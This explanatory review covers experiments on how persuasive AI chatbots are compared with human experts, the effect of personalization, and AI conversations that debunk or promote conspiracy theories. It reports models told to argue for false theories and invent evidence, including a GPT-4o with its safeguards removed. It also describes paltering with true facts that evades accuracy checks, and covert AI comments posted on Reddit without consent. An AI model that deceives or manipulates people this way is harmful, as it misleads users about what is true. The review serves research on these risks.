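Researchers can also compare persuaders who supply different amounts of information, without banning anything. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of their four experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy issues. Each participant had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI, without being told which. The AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt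 from the earlier study.

The researchers gave the human experts time to prepare and financial incentives to perform well. The best performer in each expert group won £1,000, and most experts also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The table shows each group's effect compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Attitude change (points) |
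|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Ordinary Prolific workers, no preparation | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best performers from a four-round contest with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition; chose the issues and researched them for about 8 paid hours | 8.3 |
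| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Information prompt | 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI in the same experiment was still 4.1 points ahead of them.

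No individual came close to the AI either, with the highest estimate for any one person being 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4), as one would expect if it persuades by telling people things they didn't know.

Some rules of the experiment held the human persuaders back. To keep AI-written text out, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared paragraphs might do better.

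### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI constrained to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters had.

The delay was easy to arrange, because a program could hold each message back for about 92 seconds. Length was harder, since some models kept writing more than they were told to and others less. The researchers corrected for this by setting a new target every day:

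target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length the researchers wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. Suppose the goal is 51 words, and after 40% of the conversations the model has averaged 60. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If the model averages 45 words in the remaining conversations, its final average will be 51. In practice, the constrained AI averaged 55 words per message, compared with 59 for the coached debaters.

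When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one. Under these limits, there is no sign that the AI argued better than the debaters, but it still matched people with years of competitive experience and about 16 hours of paid preparation.

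The constraint cut checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much, while their ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5 points.

The main weakness of this test is that the researchers changed length and speed together. Short messages contain fewer claims, but a wait of a minute and a half could also reduce persuasion, because people may lose interest or use the time to think of objections. Testing one AI that is only brief and another that is only slow would separate these effects.

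### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. Once the researchers adjusted for claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. When they included the number of claims and the number of words in the same analysis, which the earlier study had not done, claims predicted persuasiveness better than words did.

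The size of the drop also fits the earlier results. The constrained AI made about 25 fewer claims and lost 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. In the earlier experiment with leading commercial models, the information prompt had added 0.16 points per claim.

But this explanation doesn't easily account for the tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the debaters must have gone from roughly 3 claims to fewer than 5. The constrained AI made about 12 in messages of similar length and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have made up for the difference by choosing better claims, explaining them more fully, or in some other way that a count of claims doesn't measure.

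It is also unclear whether the claims work by informing people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total did (75% of the variation), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with it. This conflicts with the third experiment of the earlier study, in which only accurate claims were clearly associated with persuasion. People could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

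Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible mechanisms. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. The experiments can't distinguish between these mechanisms, though the last would most easily explain why false claims did as well as true ones.

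### Donations, and what was left months later

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7p. The model's prompt told it to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but the experiment did not include a group in which the AI was barred from using facts or slowed to human speed. The AI's lead thus extended to small payments of real money, but the experiment does not show that facts were the cause.

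When the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

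### Length and apparent expertise

*Just the facts* gives the best evidence against length as the main explanation, since a concise AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs. The constrained AI can't show whether length matters, because limiting length also limits information, and 37 claims don't fit into a handful of 55-word messages. None of these experiments tested the reverse, an AI that writes 294 words per message but includes only a few claims.

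Apparent expertise could work in two ways. First, people may trust a source because it is an AI. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments by Zakary Tormala and a colleague named Lu. Tormala found that people were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it, because they saw AI as better informed and less biased than a person. That trust depends on the source's reputation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

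The label can't be the whole explanation, though. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations also worked on those who thought the AI was a person. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't use a label, although many participants must have guessed that they were talking to an AI, since nobody can type 294 words in a second.

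The second possibility is that the text itself sounds expert. Stanford University (2025) describes an experiment in which people read political messages without knowing who had written them. They credited the AI's messages with logic and clear facts, and the human ones with stories and personal experience. Confident wording doesn't seem to be responsible, because the AI in the debater experiments used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for such wording didn't reduce its lead. But packing a text with names and figures can also make a writer sound expert, even if the reader takes none of them in. Neither a ban on facts nor a speed limit can rule out this explanation, because both remove the figures along with the impression they give.

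### Less arguing back

People may also put up less resistance to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue against whatever the participant had first said. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

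Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance.

The same kind of model wrote the replies under both labels, so this design rules out differences in the persuader's skill, speed or supply of facts. In an earlier debate experiment, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but FBK Magazine notes that they may have decided it was an AI because they had changed their minds. Tomaino's design avoids this problem by assigning the label at random. It doesn't establish that arguing less caused the extra persuasion, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of arguing, and people who are starting to agree will naturally argue less.

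In the debater experiments, the speed limit may have made the AI less persuasive partly because people argued back more. The constrained AI seemed more human and gave people over a minute between messages, and both might have encouraged objections. Hackenburg and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that long, rapid messages may leave people little chance to think critically. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. But the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation, because so little of either effect remained.

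*Just the facts* provides a more direct check on the role of resistance. It asked people to debate the AI, which should have made them argue more, but the conversations still reduced their conspiracy beliefs. A lack of resistance may add to an AI's effect but isn't necessary for it, at least for these beliefs.

### Relevance to the person's own reasons

Facts may persuade mainly when they answer the reasons a particular person has for a belief. Gordon Pennycook, who worked on the conspiracy experiments, told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". A model that isn't allowed to use facts can't give such answers, so the bans on facts in the Canadian and Polish experiments and in *Just the facts* removed relevance to the person's beliefs as well as information.

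*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some discussed their conspiracy theory about the attempt with an AI, some read a fixed fact sheet about it, and others talked with an AI about something unrelated. Conspiracy beliefs ended up 0.38 standard deviations weaker in the first group than in the other two groups pooled. This suggests that facts persuade more when they address what a person has said. But a conversation also contains more material than a fact sheet and is harder to ignore, and the pooled figure doesn't show how much better the conversation worked than the fact sheet alone.

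The speed limit doesn't isolate the effect of relevance either. People felt less well understood by the constrained AI, perhaps because a 55-word message leaves little room to address their concerns. To separate relevance from information, researchers would have to give everyone the same number of facts in messages of the same length, but tailor the facts to the person's own reasons in only half of the conversations.

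## Whether fitting the message to the person adds much

Personalization, often called microtargeting in politics, means using data about a person to fit a message to them. A language model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost, so many people fear it will make persuasion more powerful as well as more common. Early experiments on whether personalization makes messages more persuasive had mixed results. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political data and found no significant gain. Matz and others found that messages fitted to psychological profiles were significantly more influential, and Simchon and others found a slight gain for political advertisements reworded to suit readers' personalities.

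### When tailoring can help

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. In the town that may close its centre to cars, suppose half the residents run shops and half are parents of young children. An argument about shop takings moves shopkeepers by 6 points and parents by 3, while an argument about clean air moves shopkeepers by 2 points and parents by 5. A campaign that sends everyone the same argument should use the one about takings, which moves people by 4.5 points on average. Sending each group its better argument raises the average to 5.5.

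The campaign also has to know who belongs to which group. If its data put 70% of residents in the right group, the average falls to 4.6 points, hardly better than sending everyone the single best argument, the one about takings. If the data are right for fewer than two thirds, tailoring does worse than sending everyone that argument.

The data must also be relevant to the choice of argument. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment, the arguments people found strong varied more by party than by sex or education.

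Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested what happens when messages are tailored using wrong data about the reader. They showed people six short appeals for cancer charities, written by humans or by GPT-4.5, and let them divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities. Some appeals matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some fitted the opposite profile. For example, a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might read an appeal meant for an older, right-leaning, religious man. Wrong tailoring made appeals less effective in the first experiment, with 658 people, and correct tailoring made them more effective in the second, with 642. A real campaign would seldom get every trait wrong, so its errors would probably weaken its appeals less.

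### A generic message against three tailored approaches

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to test two theories. The first is that arguments customized to the listener's traits and beliefs persuade better than generic ones. The second, the elaboration likelihood model, holds that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument than when they rely on cues such as the speaker's status. A conversation should make people think harder, although they may use that effort to come up with objections.

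Both theories are difficult to test with human persuaders. Someone who writes a custom message for each participant causes a delay and brings their own manner to the exchange, so the message differs from a generic one in more than its fit. GPT-4 can respond at once and in a consistent tone. Argyle and colleagues had it use four approaches:

| Approach | Format | Personal data | GPT-4's task |
|---|---|---|---|
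| Generic message | One message | No | Make the most persuasive case |
| Microtargeted message | One message | Yes | Make the most persuasive case for this person |
| Direct persuasion | Six-turn conversation | Yes | Argue for the position and respond to the person |
| Motivational interview | Six-turn conversation | Yes | Ask questions that help people persuade themselves, without adding arguments |

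The data included age, sex, race, religion, income, occupation, education, place of residence, party and ideology. GPT-4 was told to use them without mentioning them. Two control groups read or chatted about board games. One experiment was about immigration and included 1,862 Americans. Another was about teachers bringing their political and social views into the classroom and included 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view.

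Argyle and colleagues expected each approach in the table to be more persuasive than the one before it, but this did not happen. The first three moved attitudes by similar amounts. The effects were typically 2.5 to 4 points, and people also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. The motivational interview, which was expected to be the most persuasive, was often the least persuasive and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more between approaches, so customization may still have had a smaller effect.

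Only the comparison between the two single messages isolates the effect of customization, because GPT-4 had personal data in both kinds of conversation. Even that comparison may not have tested whether choosing different arguments for different people helps. GPT-4o summarized the main argument of each text in a sentence, and the summaries from the four approaches largely overlapped. Argyle and colleagues took this as a sign that the approaches differed in presentation and not in the quality of their arguments. But the overlap also suggests that GPT-4 mostly gave people the same arguments in different words. In the Sunday example, that would mean sending everyone the argument about takings and adjusting the tone.

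Argyle's experiments found no clear benefit from conversation, but they could have missed one as large as that in the larger British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where conversations were about 50% more persuasive than single messages. Single messages in Argyle's experiments had an effect of only about 3 points, so a 50% increase would add about 1.5 points, which is at the limit of what those experiments could detect. The prompt for direct persuasion also told GPT-4 to imitate ordinary citizens' attempts at persuasion, which may have led it to use fewer facts.

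### What an 81% rise in odds means

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They ran 600 online debates with 900 Americans, each of whom argued for a randomly chosen side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The topics came from three sets, grouped by how strong people's opinions on them usually were. Combining the type of opponent, access to the personal facts and the topic set gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

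The debaters had ten minutes for an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues then compared how far people had moved towards their opponent's side.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 81% of people changed their minds, or that they were 81% more likely to. If half of the people who debated a human reached a given level of agreement, their odds would be 1 to 1. Raising these by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or a 64.4% chance, which is an increase of 14 percentage points. If only 20% of them had reached that level, the figure would rise to 31%, an increase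 of 11 points.

Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This is the same estimate in another form (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). It compares someone who debated GPT-4 with someone else who debated a human, and leaves out ties, which are likely on a five-point scale. If 40% of such pairs tied, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39% of all pairs and behind in 21%.

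In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data had a lead over human opponents of 0.36 steps on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of this lead arose because every other kind of debate tended to move people closer to the side they had argued for.

None of these figures shows how much the personal data contributed, because the comparison group debated humans. To measure that, GPT-4 with the data has to be compared with GPT-4 without them:

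| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against a human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data, against a human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with data, against a human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.219, and giving GPT-4 the data multiplies them by another 1.487, for a combined factor of 1.812. Only the combined change is clearly distinguishable from no effect.

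The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the P value to 0.07 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, from October 2026, still cites the 81.2% as evidence of a consensus that personalization plays a decisive role.

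### Less than half a point in longer conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalization much more precisely in their British experiments, using three methods. The simplest added the person's initial attitude score and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with these two items and nine further facts, including age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third gave all of this information to the reward model that chose among candidate replies.

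Without personalization, the effect was 8.5 points. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) across the three methods, and no more than 1 point for any method in any experiment. The gain is probably real, but it is less than a fifth of the 2.29 points added by instructing the models to use facts.

### Replies that fit the discussion

A message can also be fitted to what someone has written. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studied counterspeech, replies that challenge a toxic comment or try to calm the discussion. The study used 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit and 36 versions of a system built on Llama 2, an old and fairly small model. Every version received the toxic comment. Some also received earlier messages in the thread, ten of the user's past comments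 or a summary of the user's writing. Some were also fine-tuned on Reddit conversations or examples of counterspeech.

Almost 4,800 people rated replies from seven versions, including on how likely each reply was to persuade the toxic comment's author to be more civil. About half saw only the comment and the reply, and on this question they rated the version that used both the thread and the user's past comments above the generic one. The others also saw some background about the thread and the user, and in that group the version that stood out used the thread but no past comments. It is therefore unclear whether the user's history helped. Replies that drew on it were also about a third longer than generic ones, which may have raised their ratings.

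The four fine-tuned versions did worse than the generic one in both groups. One of them was given the same thread and past comments as a successful version, yet 91% of its replies contained no recognizable attempt at moderation, while every reply from the successful version contained one. This comparison indicates that the fine-tuning caused the poor results, not the personal information.

The raters judged how a reply might affect somebody else, and Cima and colleagues did not test whether any author became more civil. They cite a field experiment by Bär and others in which replies fitted to a hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in conversations about charity. Changing a model's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their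 donations.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different comparison groups. The 81.2% figure includes the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, while the 0.43-point figure is the gain from adding personal data to the same kind of AI conversation.

A rough conversion brings the two results closer. On a logarithmic scale, the personal data account for about two thirds of the 81.2% rise in odds. Two thirds of the 9-point lead over human opponents is 6 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 12, which includes 0.43, so the experiments don't contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people debate each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish a large benefit from a very small one.

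How much the model can say may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which leaves room for very few arguments, so choosing the right one could make a large difference. They found no meaningful difference in style between the texts GPT-4 wrote with and without data about the person, and suspect that it raised different issues instead. In the British experiments, the model had seven turns on average and could try several arguments, so it was more likely to find one that suited the person even without such data.

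A model in conversation also gets information about the person from their replies. The "non-personalized" models in the British experiments could answer every objection, so the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found measure the benefit of having information in advance, on top of what the model got from the conversation. They don't measure how much adapting to a person helps overall. This can't explain why Argyle and colleagues found so little benefit from personalizing single messages, because GPT-4 had no information about the reader when it wrote their generic message.

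The kind of information differed too. From demographic data, a campaign can only guess what someone thinks. It might send a 60-year-old shopkeeper the argument about takings, when she opposes the Sunday closure because her mother can't walk far from the car. If she tells a chatbot this, it can reply that the plan keeps parking for disabled people, without needing to know her age or job.

The simplest method in the British experiments gave the model people's own reasons and no demographic data, and it added less than a point. But people could also give the model their reasons during the conversation, so this small gain doesn't show that answering them is unimportant. Replies that used the thread got stronger ratings, which is weak evidence that answering people's reasons helps. A single message would be a better test, because the model would have the reader's reasons only if the researchers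 supplied them.

These results suggest that a persuasive chatbot gains less from a database of personal profiles than from a user who is willing to talk. Profiles matter more for advertisements and other one-way messages, where the sender can't ask questions, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from them there either. They used GPT-4, as Salvi and colleagues did, and newer models may make better use of the same data. A campaign that already holds the data might still tailor its messages for a gain of half a point, since the extra writing costs almost nothing.

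## The same method used against and for conspiracy theories

A language model that responds to a person's own reasons for a belief can change even beliefs that are hard to shift. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed. In 2026, the three and other researchers used much the same method to argue people into such theories.

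### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who answered below 50, then randomly assigned about 60% of the remaining participants to discuss the theory with the model. They gave the model these participants' reasons and ratings and instructed it to change their minds. The others were a control group and talked with the model about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking with an AI. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again.

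The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. In the British experiments on political issues, however, about 60% of the effect had gone within a month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think the change lasted because people had seriously considered the arguments. It may also have lasted because few people hear new arguments about, say, the Kennedy assassination in the following weeks, while political issues stay in the news.

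*Science* issued an expression of concern about the article in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they corrected the archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the article, and the archive still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The article's more precise estimates, 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second, predate the correction. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the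 results in two independent experiments.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About two dozen participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall on average, although the model had the same instructions. This could mean that the method works only against false theories, but with so few people the estimated change is extremely uncertain (95% interval −39 to +52 points).

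### When people think the debunker is human

An AI may seem less biased than a person, and admitting doubt to it may be less embarrassing. To test whether this matters, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they would talk with an AI and others that they would talk with an expert. GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. The conversations also reduced other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, but by only 5 points.

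The word "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the participants given this label described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The label still made no significant difference when the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference, for theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking with an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking with a human. But Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, for doubting that their partner was human. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to become suspicious, excluding them would exaggerate the effect. Even so, neither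 experiment suggests that hiding an AI behind a human identity would make it less persuasive.

### Arguing for the theory instead

The 2024 article had warned that a model without suitable safeguards might also convince people of false theories, and left open whether true arguments would work better. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75. A program then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory. This was more informative than comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

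The researchers used the same prompt for both sides, changing only the position to defend. In the first two experiments, they allowed the model to make up evidence. They used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed in the first, and the standard version in the second. In the third, they used standard GPT-4o again but told it to argue only with accurate claims. An automated fact-checker with web access scored the claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false.

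| Model | Participants | Change in belief, arguing for (points) | Change in belief, arguing against (points) | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

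Standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, as often as the version without safeguards, and was about as persuasive. The fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false. Whether the method corrected or misled people therefore depended on a small part of the prompt.

### Whether true arguments had an advantage

On average, true arguments had no clear advantage when the model was free to invent evidence. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory moved people 1.5 points more than arguing against it, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval −0.95 to 4.01). The experiments had no control group, because ratings in earlier control groups had hardly changed. But if everyone's rating would have risen by one point anyway, the true effects would be 12.6 points for and 13.1 against, so we can conclude that the two effects are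 similar in size but not which is slightly larger.

Very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for truth, but the scale may explain part of the difference. The average starting rating was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

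People also gave higher ratings to the model that argued for the theory. They said it gave them more new information (6.2 versus 5.1 out of 10) and better arguments, and they found it more collaborative, perhaps because it supported an idea they already thought had some merit. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. This difference is small and could have been due to chance in the second experiment. A combined analysis of all four experiments gives the opposite result, with higher ratings and more trust for the model that argued against the theory. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, so it is unclear whether misleading people raises their trust in AI more than correcting them does.

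### The corrective conversation

Everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then received a correction. They first read that the AI might have given them false information. GPT-4o, with a transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment initially rated their belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour at 49 out of 100. Their rating rose to 99 after the model argued for the theory and fell to 10 after the correction.

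Such a correction would be hard to provide outside an experiment. The second model had access to what the first had told the person and the instructions behind it, and the person knew they had probably been misled. Someone misled by a chatbot online may never find out. The researchers couldn't ethically leave anyone misinformed, so nobody knows whether the uncorrected effect would last two months, as the effect of debunking did.

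### An instruction to stay accurate

Telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguing against one worked about as well as before. The share of the model's claims in favour of the theories that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so it could evidently tell many true claims from false ones.

The rule worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. It often argued against it instead as it began to present accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.9 points in the others:

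(4.6 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.9

Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 points of the drop (from 11.9 to 7.9), and the model's failure to argue its side accounts for about 3 (from 7.9 to 4.6). Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to that failure, but by this calculation the weaker arguments mattered slightly more.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The new prompt both added the accuracy rule and removed the permission to make things up, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The participants, whom the researchers recruited separately, were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment. But a difference between the samples would probably have altered the effect of arguing against the theories too, and that effect hardly changed.

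Someone who wants to mislead people can also leave the accuracy rule out of the prompt, so the developer would have to build the rule into the model to restrain them.

### Misleading people with true facts

Belief in the theories rose even with the rule. The model could still choose true facts that mislead, which is called paltering, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find nothing wrong. For example, an opponent of the Sunday closure could truthfully say that shop takings in a neighbouring town fell in the month after a similar closure, and leave out that the month was January.

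The conversations are consistent with this explanation. In each experiment, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which the claims for the theory were most accurate. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random within an experiment, so these conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence behind them. Still, the model didn't need many falsehoods to raise belief. This fits the British experiments, where falsehoods also did not seem to cause the persuasion.

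An accuracy rule applied to each claim separately therefore limits fabrication much better than it limits deception. A stricter rule would also require that the facts support the conclusion and that the model leave out nothing that would change it. That is harder to check automatically because it depends on facts that aren't in the text.

### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth experiment used four newer models with their usual safeguards and again allowed them to make up evidence. Three of them mostly did as instructed.

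| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its developer, OpenAI, had built a model that usually resisted such instructions even without an accuracy rule in the prompt. The other three models did not usually resist, so developers don't build in this resistance by default. Those three were also more persuasive than GPT-4o had been, although the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, which may account for some of the difference.

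Before and after the conversation, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. True arguments had a large advantage here. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After a model argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour of it rose by about 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, and by 4 with Gemini 3 Pro, but any of these increases could be due to chance.

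Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot could convince many people of a conspiracy theory without many of them posting about it. However, the researchers didn't want to cause anyone to publish a real post, so they made the posts an exercise, and the finding rests on what people said they would do.

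## A covert experiment with AI comments on Reddit

The people who discussed conspiracy theories with an AI had agreed to take part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not. They posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum Tan and colleagues had studied, through accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary members. They dropped the full paper after a public outcry, so their results survive only in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

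### How the researchers produced the comments

A program screened out posts that called for knowledge of events after 2023, which some models lacked. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions. In the generic version, the model received only the post. In the personalized version, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the community-style version, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on past comments that had changed a poster's mind, to teach it the forum's style and unwritten rules.

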